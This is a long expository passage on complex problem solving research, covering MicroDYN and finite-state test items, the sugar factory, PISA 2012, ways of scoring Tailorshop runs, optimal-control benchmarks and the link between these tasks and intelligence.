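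| *c* = 1 | 10 | 18 | none |

The zero round is easy to leave out because it looks like doing nothing, but the other rounds are misleading without it. A participant who compares each result with the starting values will see *y* fall from 20 to 18 after changing *a* and after changing *c*, and will conclude that both inputs lower *y*. They will also estimate the effect of *b* as 1 instead of 3. Funke recommends the zero round because it shows the system's own dynamics most clearly. Funke also suggests using large inputs once it is clear that they do no harm, because their effects are easier to see.

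If the participant had instead set all three inputs to 1 at once, the system would have gone to (12, 21). That result fits the true equations, but it also fits many other sets of equations, including one in which *c* is the only input that has an effect.

Four rounds are enough for this item if no output affects another, as in most MicroDYN items, but they can't prove that none does. The next value of *y* could depend on five weights, one for each output and one for each input, and four rounds give only four equations. The fall from 20 to 18 fits the rule that *y* loses a tenth of its value, but it also fits a rule in which the next *y* is 0.8*y* + 0.2*x*, since 16 + 2 = 18. To decide between them, the participant can skip the reset after the round with *a* = 1 and leave all inputs at zero for another round. From (12, 18), *y* falls to 16.2 under the true rule and to 16.8 under the alternative.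 After this fifth round, the participant knows every weight in both tables.

### Steering to a target

In the next phase the participant has to bring the outputs to given values. Wu and Molnár's students had 90 seconds and at most four steps. They also saw the correct diagram, so that someone who had drawn a wrong one could still solve this part. Suppose the targets in the example are *x* = 22 and *y* = 30, and each input can take whole numbers from −4 to 4. One step isn't enough, because *x* has to rise by 12 and would need *a* = 6. Two steps are:

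| Step | Inputs | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | *a* = 3, *b* = 4 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 18 + 12 = 30 |
| 2 | *a* = 3, *b* = 1 | 16 + 6 = 22 | 27 + 3 = 30 |

Output *y* reaches its target after the first step but doesn't stay there by itself. Someone who thinks *y* is finished and sets *b* back to 0 will end at (22, 27). Funke therefore divides control of such a system into two subgoals, reaching the target and then holding the system there against its own dynamics.

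### What makes an item hard

Greiff and Funke tested 15 systems on 50 people to find out which features cause difficulty. Variables that had no function, like *c* in the example, made it harder to draw the correct diagram. Systems with four links were not reliably harder than systems with two. Side effects caused the most difficulty. Participants often failed to notice them or mistook them for direct effects of an input.

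That mistake is easy to make. If *x* also raised *y* in the example, raising *a* would raise *x* in the first round and *y* in the second. A participant who saw both outputs rise might draw arrows from *a* to each of them and none from *x* to *y*. The diagram would predict the direction of both changes correctly, so only their timing would reveal the mistake.

In the same trial, drawing the correct diagram correlated only weakly with steering well, at about 0.15. Greiff and Funke suspected that their way of scoring the diagrams had partly caused some of the odd results. In later versions the two scores correlated highly, although researchers could still tell them apart statistically.

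### Machines with buttons

Many devices don't fit an equation of this kind. Pressing a button on a ticket machine brings up another screen rather than raising a quantity by 2, and the next screen depends on the current screen as well as the button. Mathematicians call such a system a finite state automaton. MicroFIN is a test made of small automata, just as MicroDYN is made of linear equations. *Complex Problem Solving and Organizational Psychology* (Neubert, 2016) includes work on extending CPS assessment to these automata.

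Funke gives a minimal automaton with three states and two buttons. The table lists the state that follows each press:

| Current state | Button 1 | Button 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

Pressing button 2 in state 0 does nothing. In the linear example, a test like this was enough to show that *c* had no effect, but here the button does work in state 1. Button 1 moves the machine forward from states 0 and 1, but from state 2 it sends the machine back to the start. To know the machine completely, a person has to try both buttons in all three states, which takes six tests. Changing one thing at a time is still sensible, but the result of a test in one state may not hold in the others.

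Observers also find it harder to judge whether someone is exploring well. Funke points out that pressing the same key three times may be pointless on one screen and an efficient way through a menu on another. An automaton is at least easy to check for errors. When Funke and a colleague reconstructed a video recorder as an automaton, they found mistakes in its instruction manual.

The Genetics Lab, which psychologists in Luxembourg developed for schools, again uses numerical effects. Pupils follow the same sequence as in MicroDYN: they change the genes of invented creatures and observe how their traits respond, record the links in a diagram, and then try to bring the traits to target values. Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2017), in *Sometimes More is Too Much*, group the Genetics Lab with MicroDYN and MicroFIN as "multiple complex systems".

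### The sugar factory

One of the oldest small systems has only one input and one output. In experiments that Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent published in 1984, participants ran a sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce. If *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* the current output in thousands of tonnes, the next output is:

*P*′ = 2*W* − *P* + *r*

Here *r* is a random disturbance of −1, 0 or 1, and both the workforce and the output stay between 1 and 12. This is the general equation with a weight of −1 in *A*, a weight of 2 in *B* and some noise. The negative weight makes the factory hard to understand. Suppose output is 6, the target is 9 and there is no noise. If the manager sets the workforce at 900, output rises to 12, and if the manager keeps it there, output alternates between 6 and 12. A workforce of 900 would keep output at 9 if it had already reached that level.

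Practice made people better at keeping the factory near its target, but not at answering questions about how it worked. Explaining the principle to them instead improved their answers but not their control of the factory. Berry and Broadbent took this as a sign that people learn to explain a system and to control it in different ways. If they were right, a test that scores diagrams would miss some of what people know.

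Funke, Axel Buchner and Berry later offered a simpler explanation. They treated the factory as a finite state automaton and counted how many different transitions each person had seen. Someone who controls the factory well keeps output near 9,000 tonnes and sees few other situations. This person may never have seen what 400 workers produce when output stands at 2,000 tonnes, and so may be unprepared for a question about it. A poor manager, whose output varied widely, may well have seen that case. As this account predicts, people who had seen more transitions answered more questions correctly.

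This makes the sugar factory much weaker evidence for a separate, wordless kind of learning, although it does not rule such learning out. Other studies found substantial positive correlations between system knowledge and control performance when people had enough time, were encouraged to learn about the system, and took a sufficiently detailed knowledge test. MicroDYN creates much the same conditions, since it gives people time to explore the system before they have to reach a target.

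### Half an hour in PISA

The largest use of small interactive systems so far was in PISA 2012. PISA's 2003 problem-solving test had given pupils all the information they needed at the start. *From interactive to collaborative problem solving* (Greiff, 2012) describes the new test as built around problems that required pupils to interact with a system to find the relevant facts. PISA called this interactive problem solving, but Greiff traces it directly to Dörner's and Funke's research.

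In one published item, pupils get an MP3 player without instructions and have to find out what its buttons do. The player is an automaton, like the three-state machine above. In another item, they work out how three unlabelled sliders on an air conditioner affect temperature and humidity. This is similar to the example with *a*, *b* and *c*. PISA distinguishes four processes in such tasks: exploring the problem, representing it, planning and carrying out a solution, and monitoring progress.

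About 85,000 fifteen-year-olds in 44 countries and economies took the test. The OECD, which runs PISA, set the average of its member countries at 500 points and the standard deviation at 100, so about two-thirds of pupils score between 400 and 600. Singapore came first with 562 points, followed by South Korea with 561 and Japan with 552. On average across the OECD, about one pupil in five scored below the OECD's baseline level, and about one in nine reached the top two levels. Results in problem solving and mathematics correlated at 0.81.

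These results show that small systems can work as a test in dozens of countries and languages, which would not have been feasible with Lohhausen. The results are harder to interpret as a measure of CPS. Roughly a third of the tasks were static, with all the information on the screen from the start, so the national averages mix CPS with the older kind of problem solving. One would also expect a high correlation with mathematics if both depend heavily on reasoning.

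Comparing countries raises another difficulty, because people from different cultures may interpret even small abstract systems differently, as they do lifelike microworlds. Funke (2014), in *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving require different forms*, leaves open whether they do. Test developers try to prevent such differences by using vague labels such as "controller 2". But they can't know how closely each pupil's expectations about an air conditioner, for example, match the equations used to simulate it, and an item whose equations contradict common sense will be harder than its structure suggests.

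### Are small systems complex?

Funke helped create MicroDYN and became one of its main critics. He had presented it as a sound measure of selected aspects of CPS, and he objected when others began to treat it as a measure of the whole. In 2014 he argued that small systems and lifelike microworlds require different kinds of causal thinking. Participants can analyse a small system completely in about three minutes. They don't have time to do this in Tailorshop, so they have to rely on general knowledge, such as the idea that better-paid workers are more satisfied. Funke also notes that people can't find out how to improve a relationship with a partner by VOTAT alone.

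Dörner and Funke later objected that small systems are predictable and can be solved with a single strategy. The worked example supports their objection, because after five rounds the participant knows every weight and can calculate the state of the system after any sequence of inputs. VOTAT works so well because the effects in a linear system add up. Raising *a* by 1 raises *x* by 2 whatever the values of *b*, *x* and *y*, so separate tests are enough to predict any combination. In a shirt factory, by contrast, a price cut has a different effect when the storeroom is full than when it is empty. Funke attributes VOTAT's failure in Tailorshop to the number of variables and the lack of time, but even with unlimited time its results would hold only for the month in which the manager obtained them.

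Schoppek and Fischer compared MicroDYN with the five features of complex problems and found that it largely lacks most of them. The example has the same shortcomings. Its two goals can't conflict, because *a* moves only *x* and *b* moves only *y*. Its links are hidden only during exploration, since the diagram is on the screen during steering. It does have own dynamics, unlike many MicroDYN items. An early set had none, and in two later studies 64% and 42% of the items had them. But the example's four steps give its dynamics little time to take effect. Without intervention, *y* falls from 20 to about 13 in four rounds, and would fall below 6 over the twelve months of a Tailorshop run.

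Some of these shortcomings come from the items that test developers chose to write, and the general equation allows harder ones. Funke's own example from 2001 has inputs *A* and *B* and outputs *Y* and *Z*:

*Y*′ = 2*A*

*Z*′ = 3*A* − 2*B* + 0.5*Y* + 0.9*Z*

If both outputs start at zero and the participant sets *A* to 1 for a single round, *Z* rises to 3. In the next round, with both inputs back at zero, *Z* rises to 3.7 because *Y* has begun to push it up, and it declines only after that. A participant who looked only at the first result would underestimate the effect of *A*. So even a small system can have delayed and indirect effects. Participants can still work it out by patiently testing one input at a time, and Funke concedes that neither linear equations nor finite state automata can capture some behaviour of real systems, such as chaos.

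In *What you see is what you (don't) get*, Greiff and Martin (2014) defend small systems in reply to Funke by distinguishing a particular instrument from CPS as an underlying attribute. On this view, a test need not reproduce every feature of complex problems if it captures the skills that people need for them. They add that research with the larger microworlds has failed to identify an underlying attribute of this kind. Small systems, however, give reliable scores for two skills, acquiring knowledge about a system and applying it.

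The example supports part of this defence because it isolates these skills. Knowing about shirts or towns doesn't help, and when a participant fails, the reason is usually easy to find. They may have changed two inputs at once, left out the zero round, or forgotten that *y* shrinks. The causes of a bankruptcy in Tailorshop are much harder to separate. With a dozen such items, a tester can also see whether someone repeats a mistake.

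The example can't show that these are the core skills of CPS. The mayors of Lohhausen failed because they never worked out what they wanted, jumped from topic to topic, or lost their composure when things went badly. In a five-minute MicroDYN item, the tester supplies the goal, there is only one topic, and the next item starts afresh. If the skills that prevent those failures are the core of CPS, MicroDYN doesn't measure that core.

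VOTAT may also be less informative about people who already know it. In a study of 4,371 Hungarian pupils aged 9 to 18, those who used VOTAT deliberately were the best problem solvers. Among 1,343 first-year students at a Hungarian university, Wu and Molnár classed 84.3% as proficient users of exploration strategies and only 6.5% as "non-performing explorers". A strategy that most students have mastered can't explain many of the differences between them. VOTAT can also be taught. Greiff cites experiments in which pupils who learned to vary one factor at a time in science lessons applied the principle to new subjects, and regards this as evidence for a general skill that schools should care about. A critic could equally say that a test whose results depend on a short course in experimental method isn't measuring anything as deep as intelligence.

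Performance in MicroDYN also depends on more than VOTAT. *Complex Problem Solving Beyond the Psychometric Approach* (Schoppek, Kluge and colleagues, 2018) reports that pupils who explored effectively tended to steer better, but that effective exploration was neither necessary nor sufficient for good control. This may be because, as in the worked example, a pupil who explored badly can use the diagram on the screen and correct the course after each step, while one who explored perfectly may still forget to keep *b* at 1. The finding weakens the objection that a single strategy is all a participant needs, but it also means that a good steering score doesn't prove the participant understood the system.

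Making the items harder would not settle the matter. *Beyond Psychometrics* (Beckmann, Birney and Goode, 2017) distinguishes complexity, which depends on the mental demands of a task and its setting, from difficulty, which is how well people cope with those demands. A few more idle inputs like *c* would make the example more difficult, as they did in Greiff and Funke's trial, but would not make it more like governing a town.

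Better evidence comes from an experiment by Schoppek and Fischer, in which participants practised on MicroDYN and then worked on Dynamis2, a set of control tasks that run in real time. Practice on MicroDYN improved performance on Dynamis2 through a variant of VOTAT. To detect own dynamics, Schoppek and Fischer recommend a strategy of this kind, in which the solver gives one input a brief push and watches the effect travel through the system, as in the fifth round of the worked example. So at least one skill that people practise on small systems is also useful in systems that change in real time. But Dynamis2 is still a control task, so the result does not show that the skill would help a participant acting as mayor of Lohhausen.

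Schoppek and Fischer would accept MicroDYN as a quick screening test if it predicted performance in larger and more dynamic systems. For a full measure of CPS, they want further tests of whether people can recognise vicious circles and exponential growth, allow for delayed effects, weigh conflicting goals, and decide which of many variables they can safely ignore. There is a separate, statistical dispute over whether MicroDYN's scores are more valid than Tailorshop's. Kretzschmar (2017), in *Sometimes Less Is Not Enough*, and Funke and colleagues both reject the conclusions that Greiff and colleagues drew from a direct comparison of the two.

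## How performance in a simulated system is scored

A Tailorshop run produces a log file of every decision and monthly figure. Researchers have derived several scores from such files, and the choice of score often changes who appears to have managed the factory well. In *Optimization as an Analysis Tool for Human Complex Problem Solving*, Sager, Barth and colleagues cite Wenke and Frensch's warning that studies of the same scenario frequently reach different conclusions when they measure success differently. Researchers therefore have to define success in a microworld before they can test whether it correlates with IQ.

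### Two managers, five scores

Suppose Ines and Karl each take over a shirt factory worth 100,000 and have twelve months to make it worth as much as possible. Ines spends heavily on machines. Her company's value falls by 4,000 a month for seven months, then rises by 12,000 a month for five. Karl changes little, and his company gains 1,000 a month. The figures are invented, but the early losses are realistic. In Tailorshop, a small machine costs 10,000 and adds at most 8,000 to the company's value, so a manager who buys two and otherwise breaks even will seem to lose at least 4,000 that month.

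| Score | Ines | Karl | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company value after 12 months | 132,000 | 112,000 | Ines |
| Months in which the value rose | 5 | 12 | Karl |
| Distance from targets | 3.0 | 1.8 | Karl |
| Correct answers about causal links, out of 42 | 30 | 26 | Ines |
| Exploration months with only one setting changed, out of 6 | 1 | 4 | Karl |

The first two scores give different results because Ines gave up value early to gain more later. She did better at what the instructions asked for but scored far lower on the count of good months.

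A distance score suits tasks with target values, such as MicroDYN. Suppose the factory's owner wanted a company worth 130,000 and an empty storeroom, and Ines ended with 300 unsold shirts and Karl with 20. The researcher needs a common unit to combine money and shirts in one number. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated farm by giving each variable a tolerance. The researcher can divide each deviation by its tolerance, square the results, add them up and take the square root. With tolerances of 10,000 in money and 100 shirts, Ines is 3.0 from the targets and Karl 1.8. If the researcher raises the shirt tolerance to 500, Ines's distance shrinks to 0.6 and Karl's stays at 1.8, so Ines is now closer to the targets. The formula also penalises Ines slightly for making the company worth 2,000 more than the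 owner wanted.

The fourth score measures system knowledge. Süß and Kretzschmar showed participants sets of four Tailorshop variables and asked them to draw an arrow between any two with a direct causal link, marking it plus or minus for the direction of the effect. The test covers 42 pairs, six per set. They also asked multiple-choice questions, had participants judge rules of thumb, and gave them a screenshot of the factory with six possible decisions to choose from. Among 137 Berlin school students, the combined knowledge score after two runs correlated at 0.46 with control performance, so each score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

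The last row is a process score that counts how often a manager used VOTAT, according to the log of the exploration run. A low count is harder to interpret in Tailorshop than in a small system, because six months are too few to test about twelve settings one at a time. Ines may have had good reasons to change several at once.

Scores can disagree as much in real runs as in these invented ones. In *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011) had 158 employees from companies around Heidelberg, aged 43 on average, manage Tailorshop for twelve simulated months. They calculated each participant's total gain or loss, which ranks people in the same order as the company's final value, and the number of months in which that value rose. The two scores correlated at only 0.13, so one was almost no help in predicting the other.

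### How much one run can tell

The twelve months of a Tailorshop run can't count as twelve test items, because each month depends on the ones before it. Averaging reduces luck only when the luck is different each time. If one attempt has reliability *r*, and the errors in different attempts are unrelated, the total of *n* equally good attempts has this reliability:

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Danner and colleagues tried to find a monthly score that would work like a test item. They first tried the monthly change in company value, with a statistical model in which every month measures the same underlying performance equally well and the errors are unrelated. The model fitted the data very badly. This may be because some plans, like Ines's, require losses first and gains later, so no single month is typical of the whole run.

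The researchers then recorded only whether the simulated company's value rose or fell each month. The same model fitted acceptably once they left out the first month. They estimated the reliability of a single month's result at 0.70, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.96 for the number of rises over eleven months. Heidelberg University, which distributes the Tailorshop software, recommends this scoring method.

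A reliability of 0.96 would be excellent for any psychological test, but a second run might not rank people in nearly the same order. A factory with too many workers and too low a price loses money month after month until the manager notices, and the statistical model can't separate this persistence from a lasting difference between managers. The model also assumes that a continuous tendency underlies each rise or fall. The 0.70 refers to that tendency, so a simple count of rises is probably less reliable than the formula suggests.

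The count was also low for most of the group's run. On average, the value rose in 3.6 of the eleven months for men and 2.25 for women. Men and women did not differ significantly on Raven's matrices or on a simulated space flight, another test of dynamic decisions. Danner and colleagues conclude that the difference is specific to Tailorshop. A very reliable score can still partly reflect something other than skill with complex systems, such as willingness to take business risks.

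Some evidence still suggests that the count is the better score. It correlated at 0.31 with performance in the space flight, compared with 0.03 for the total change in value. But when Danner and colleagues capped the extreme monthly figures of just seven participants, the correlation for total change rose to 0.24. The two scores had similar correlations with supervisors' ratings of the employees' work, at 0.19 for the count and 0.15 for the uncapped change. Much of the count's advantage may therefore come from being less affected by a few extreme results. Süß and Kretzschmar dealt with extreme results by converting final values into ranks.

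Each student managed two different shirt factories, with different starting values and economic conditions, in runs of about 50 minutes each. The two results correlated at 0.67, which directly estimates the reliability of one run. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the two runs together have a reliability of 0.80. This is a good deal better than critics of "one-item-testing" might have expected, but both runs took place on the same day, so a student who was tired or unusually keen would have been so in both. Over a year, the correlation was 0.49, though some of that drop may reflect small changes to the program between the two studies.

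Many short items can together achieve the same reliability, even if each one is unreliable on its own. Suppose a five-minute small system has a reliability of 0.25. Twelve of them reach 0.80 in an hour, while the two Tailorshop runs take 100 minutes to reach the same figure. This is the statistical case for MicroDYN, and it holds as long as a mistake on one item doesn't carry over to the next.

Birney and Beckmann (2022), in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, object to judging such tasks by stability. Psychologists developed concepts such as retest reliability for abilities they assumed to be stable, whereas a microworld is interesting because people learn and adapt while they work on it. The objection has force if people learn at different rates, because their ranking will then change in a second run even without measurement error. If everyone improved equally, the correlation between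 runs would stay the same. But researchers can't separate learning from luck with a single run, so they need more runs per person to study how people adapt.

### The best result still possible

Sager and colleagues wanted a score that would also show when a manager went wrong. The final value doesn't reveal this, and monthly gains can make a good decision look bad. They compare the task to using a hair dryer to make a pendulum swing as high as possible, where letting it swing back can be better than always pushing it the same way. The psychologist Walter Hussy had already argued in 1985 that the problem would remain until someone could calculate the best path and compare participants with it.

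To do so, Sager and colleagues took the equations from the original BASIC program and restated Tailorshop as an optimal-control problem, in which one looks for the best sequence of decisions in a system that changes over time. Let *x*ₖ be the state of the factory after *k* months and *u*ₖ the decisions for the next month. The task is then to choose the decisions that

maximise *F*(*x*₁₂), where *x*ₖ₊₁ = *G*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) for *k* = *s*, …, 11

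*F* is the company's final value and *G* stands for Tailorshop's equations. The calculation starts from the company's state after the participant has run it for *s* months. With *s* = 0 it gives the best result possible from the start, with *s* = 1 the best result still possible after the participant's first month, and so on. This figure can never rise, because it already assumes the best possible decisions in every remaining month. Any fall over a month is the value that the participant lost through that month's decisions.

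The simplified shirt factory from earlier, in which the manager raised the price from 50 to 60 and then cut it to 40, is small enough to work out by hand. It makes 400 shirts a month at a total cost of 18,000, and monthly demand is 1,000 minus twelve times the price. Only cash counts at the end. Charging 50 throughout would earn 6,000 in three months. Charging 60 in the first month instead loses 1,200 and leaves 120 shirts unsold. The best plan from there is to charge 45 for the remaining two months and sell 460 shirts in each, which earns 5,400 and brings the total to 4,200.

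| Month | Price | Change in cash | Best total still possible afterwards | Lost through the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 6,000 | |
| 1 | 60 | −1,200 | 4,200 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 40 | +2,800 | 3,600 | 600 |
| 3 | 40 | −2,000 | −400 | 4,000 |

The manager was right to cut the price in month 2 but cut it too far, at a cost of 600, although the cash column makes the month look like a success. By far the most expensive mistake was keeping the price at 40 in month 3, when there were no leftover shirts to clear. The three losses add up to 6,400, the difference between the best possible result and the actual one.

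For the real Tailorshop, Sager and colleagues solved 2,088 such problems, one for each of twelve months for 174 participants. On average, the best final value they found fell from about 398,000 at the start to about 221,000 before the last month. They could also estimate which decisions within a month lowered this value, by calculating how much it would change if one decision changed slightly. One participant charged 53 for a shirt in the last month, when the best price was about 65. Each extra unit of price would have added about 473 to the final value, so the low price reduced it by very roughly 5,600. The same participant spent 3,700 on advertising that month, although it could only affect demand after the simulation ended.

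The method also accounts for unequal conditions. In this experiment, the program added 20,000 a month to the capital of 42 participants and took 8,000 a month from another 42, regardless of their decisions. Their raw final values would mostly have reflected these changes, but Sager and colleagues could include them in each person's calculation.

For most participants, the new score gave similar results to the older ones based on monthly gains. Sager and colleagues say this is because hardly anyone found the investments that would have made the scores differ most, such as stocking up on material when it was cheap. They expect larger differences when people play repeatedly and learn. On a first run, the new calculation is therefore more useful for locating people's mistakes than for correcting their ranking.

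Scoring participants against a computed optimal plan is less exact than the word "optimal" suggests. In the original program, each additional van raises demand without limit, so there is no best result unless someone fixes the number of vans. Sager and colleagues fixed it at the number each participant had bought, so the scores did not assess decisions about vans, which could have mattered more than any others. Even with only two months left to plan, a solver that guarantees the best answer ran for seven hours and then exhausted the computer's memory. For the full analysis, they used faster methods, which find a plan that no small change can improve but may miss a better plan that differs more. Most of these calculations also allowed fractions of a machine or a worker.

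In *A Decomposition Approach for a New Test-Scenario in Complex Problem Solving*, Engelhart, Funke and Sager built a new version of the simulation, the IWR Tailorshop, with its mathematics in mind. Managers now open a limited number of production and distribution sites instead of buying machines and vans. The method guaranteed to find the best plan still needed far more than ten minutes to plan three simulated months, so they split the problem into smaller parts. The solutions to these parts give an upper limit on what anyone could achieve, which could serve as a fixed benchmark for any player, human or AI agent.

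Engelhart, Funke and Sager (2017) used optimal solutions to teach people in *A web-based feedback study on optimization-based training and analysis*. In the study, 94 participants played four rounds of the IWR Tailorshop, each lasting ten simulated months. Six groups received different kinds of feedback during training and then played without any. Feedback based on optimal solutions improved knowledge of the system, early learning and later performance, especially when it was shown as arrows. The groups were small, averaging about 16 people. The experiment is good evidence that people can correct the mistakes identified by this method, but everyone trained and performed in the same microworld, so it did not test whether they would then manage a different system better.

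### Scoring when the goals are vague

All these calculations need an explicit goal, but Süß and Kretzschmar count vague goals among the typical features of complex problems. If the briefing leaves the goal open, as in Lohhausen, a score may measure success at something the participant never tried to do. For example, a mayor who spent the town's savings on jobs for young people may have done what they set out to do and still failed by the experimenters' standards.

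Süß and Kretzschmar accept that a single clear goal makes a task less like real life, but argue that researchers can't compare people's success in a standard way without one. Tailorshop's instruction to maximise the company's value provides such a goal. However, it also means that participants don't have to decide what to aim for, which Dörner considered an essential demand, so the task can't show how well they do this.

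A stated goal can combine several aims. Engelhart and colleagues note that *F* could be a weighted mix of profit, reputation and other aims. Singhi and colleagues set such a trade-off for their simulated farm, where participants had 20 steps to bring five variables close to zero. Participants scored 0.3 for each step at the goal and lost 0.005 for each unit of fertiliser or pesticide, so one more step at the goal made up for 60 units. Other researchers might prefer a different ratio, but participants who know the ratio can at least plan accordingly. Researchers should also fix the weights before they see any results, or they could choose the ones that favour their hypothesis.

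If one manager does better than another on every goal, that manager ranks higher under any weighting. But Ines ended with the more valuable company and Karl with fewer unsold shirts, so ranking them requires deciding how much unsold shirts matter relative to the company's value.

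## How complex problem solving relates to IQ, and what it adds

In Putz-Osterloh's early Tailorshop experiments, published in 1981, intelligence test scores barely predicted how well people managed the shirt factory. Lohhausen had produced the same result, and both seemed to support Dörner's view that IQ tests don't measure what managing a complex system requires. Ten years later, a review of eleven studies still found no sign that intelligence predicts success in microworlds, as Weise (2024) reports in *Shedding Light on the Still Fuzzy Relationship*.

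Putz-Osterloh had measured success by counting the months in which the factory's cash rose. This penalises investment, because buying a machine reduces cash. Funke (1983), in *Einige Bemerkungen zu Problemen der Problemlöseforschung*, instead counted the months with a rise in total capital, which includes machines, vans and stock. He gave an advanced version of Raven's matrices to 105 first-year psychology students and invited the top and bottom quarters to run the factory. Among the 48 who provided usable data, the high scorers increased total capital in 3.96 of the twelve months on average, and the low scorers in 2.25. On Putz-Osterloh's measure, the two groups did not differ reliably.

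Fourteen of the students ran the factory again two weeks later. Their cash counts from the two runs correlated at only 0.20, while their capital counts correlated at 0.80. Fourteen volunteers are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. But if the cash count was anywhere near that unreliable, the early results were weak evidence that intelligence doesn't matter.

The effect Funke found was still modest. Intelligence accounted for about 8% of the variation in the capital count, even though comparing extreme groups tends to exaggerate differences. The result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, but Funke had chosen a 10% threshold in advance. The intelligence researcher Adolf Otto Jäger remarked that the effect was not exactly "intoxicating". But even the "low" group scored at about the 75th percentile of the test's norms, so a more varied sample might have shown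 a stronger link.

### Showing people how the system works

Half of Funke's students also had a diagram of how the factory's variables affect one another. Putz-Osterloh and a colleague, Gerd Lüer, had argued that intelligence tests measure how well people analyse information that is in plain view. If so, a diagram should help intelligent people most. It had no clear effect on success in either group. Students with the diagram changed about 48% of the available settings, compared with 38% for the others, but got no better results. The experiment was too small to rule out that the diagram helped high scorers more, and Funke didn't record how much the students used it.

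Goode and Beckmann later found a clear effect of this kind. Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (2017), in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, report that reasoning was closely related to performance when participants received information about the system's structure, and only loosely related when they did not. Goode and Beckmann thought it unlikely that students would learn the structure just by interacting with the system. This makes sense if people need some knowledge of a system before they can reason about it. Someone who doesn't know that wages affect motivation can't deduce how a pay cut will affect production, however well they reason.

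It also suggests one reason results vary so much between tests. MicroDYN shows everyone the correct diagram before they start steering, so reasoning should matter most there. In Tailorshop, people usually have to work out the links themselves.

### An average correlation of 0.43

*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 47 studies, with 60 independent samples and 13,740 participants. The average correlation between complex problem solving and intelligence was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.49), or 0.40 without outliers. The early claim that the two are unrelated is therefore wrong as a general statement.

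A correlation of 0.43 means that each score accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. If both scores are normally distributed, about 64 of every 100 people who are above average on one will also be above average on the other, compared with 50 if the scores were unrelated. *Overemphasized “g”* (Stankov, 2017) concludes from the same correlation that CPS tasks could plausibly replace intelligence tests in some situations. That is hard to accept for decisions about individuals, since the two tests would put more than a third of people on opposite sides of the average.

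The average correlation varied widely with the kind of task. It was 0.58 for small systems and 0.34 for lifelike microworlds, according to Süß and Kretzschmar. (Weise and Kyllonen and colleagues give 0.59 for small systems.) For single systems with linear equations and an artificial setting, it was 0.47. The kind of intelligence test seemed to matter less. CPS had an average correlation of 0.47 with reasoning tests and 0.36 with tests of general intelligence, but this difference was not statistically significant.

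Stadler and colleagues did not separately examine studies that combined small systems with a broad intelligence test. Weise cites several such studies, which report correlations between 0.65 and 0.85. At least some of these figures come from statistical models that remove measurement error, so they are not directly comparable with 0.58.

### How much of the gap is measurement error

Part of the gap may come from the unreliable scores of many lifelike microworlds. Researchers can estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error by dividing it by the highest value that the two reliabilities allow:

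corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Suppose that intelligence tests have a reliability of 0.9, small systems 0.8 and lifelike microworlds 0.5. The two averages then become:

lifelike microworlds: 0.34 / √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51

small systems: 0.58 / √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

The gap shrinks by about a quarter. To close it completely, the reliability of lifelike microworlds would have to be about 0.27. Putz-Osterloh's cash count may well have been that unreliable, so measurement error could explain many of the early null results, but it is a poor explanation for results based on better scores. With the reliability of 0.67 that a single Tailorshop run had in Berlin, the correlation for lifelike microworlds rises only to 0.44, and the gap is as wide as it was before the correction. Weise likewise reports that correcting for plausible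 reliabilities did not change the general pattern of the meta-analysis.

The Berlin experiment allows a more direct check, because its two runs together had a reliability of 0.80, the same as the small systems in the calculation above. The students' reasoning scores were also stable, correlating at 0.90 over a year. Reasoning correlated at 0.34 with success in the factories, or 0.40 after correction for measurement error, far below the 0.68 estimated for small systems. A single group of 137 students isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that measurement error doesn't fully explain the weak correlation, and that people need something besides reasoning to run a lifelike microworld well.

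### What people already know

Complex problem solving tests may measure knowledge of the subject as well as reasoning. Süß and Kretzschmar argue that such knowledge is irrelevant in small systems, but that people draw on it in lifelike microworlds and can't solve some lifelike problems without it. People who know about business may therefore do well in Tailorshop without exceptional reasoning.

The Berlin students took an unusually thorough intelligence test, with 45 tasks covering reasoning, memory, speed and creativity, each with words, numbers and figures. They also answered 25 questions about economic terms, and took a long test on the shirt factory itself before they managed it. The correlations with their later success were:

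| Score | Correlation with success in Tailorshop |
|---|---|
| General intelligence | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 0.34 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.36 |
| Knowledge of economics | 0.36 |
| Knowledge of the factory beforehand | 0.51 |

General intelligence predicted performance less well than reasoning did because the overall score included memory and speed, which were almost unrelated to success. A researcher who used only that score would have concluded that intelligence accounts for 5% of the variation in performance, but the four abilities entered as separate predictors accounted for 15%. The knowledge tests accounted for 34%.

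Süß and Kretzschmar then estimated how much reasoning contributed directly and how much through knowledge. The direct contribution was too small to distinguish from zero. Students who reasoned well knew more about the factory before they took charge of it, and this knowledge was associated with better results. They may have learned more economics over the years or drawn better conclusions from the introduction they had just received. Süß and Kretzschmar connect this with the psychologist Raymond Cattell's "investment" theory, in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge.

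If that is right, the low correlation between intelligence and Tailorshop understates how much intelligence matters, because part of its effect came before the run began. The analysis can't prove this, because Süß and Kretzschmar assumed the order of cause and effect, and something else, such as a student's interest in business, could improve both knowledge and performance. The factory test also measured more than what students knew before the study, since everyone had completed two guided practice months and two of the three groups had extra opportunities to learn about the system.

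In the second experiment, 152 university students in Magdeburg managed FSYS, a simulated forestry company with 85 variables. They planted, felled and fertilised trees in five forests over 50 simulated months. The designers had invented the names of the trees and pests so that knowing about real forests would help little. This largely worked, as scores on a forestry quiz correlated at only 0.16 with success, which was not statistically significant.

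Reasoning correlated 0.34 with performance in both Tailorshop and FSYS. If prior knowledge had kept the correlation low in Tailorshop, the correlation should have been higher in FSYS. The equal correlations count against this explanation, though not decisively, because each student managed the FSYS forests only once. If that single run had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation corrected for unreliability would be about 0.51, compared with 0.40 for Tailorshop.

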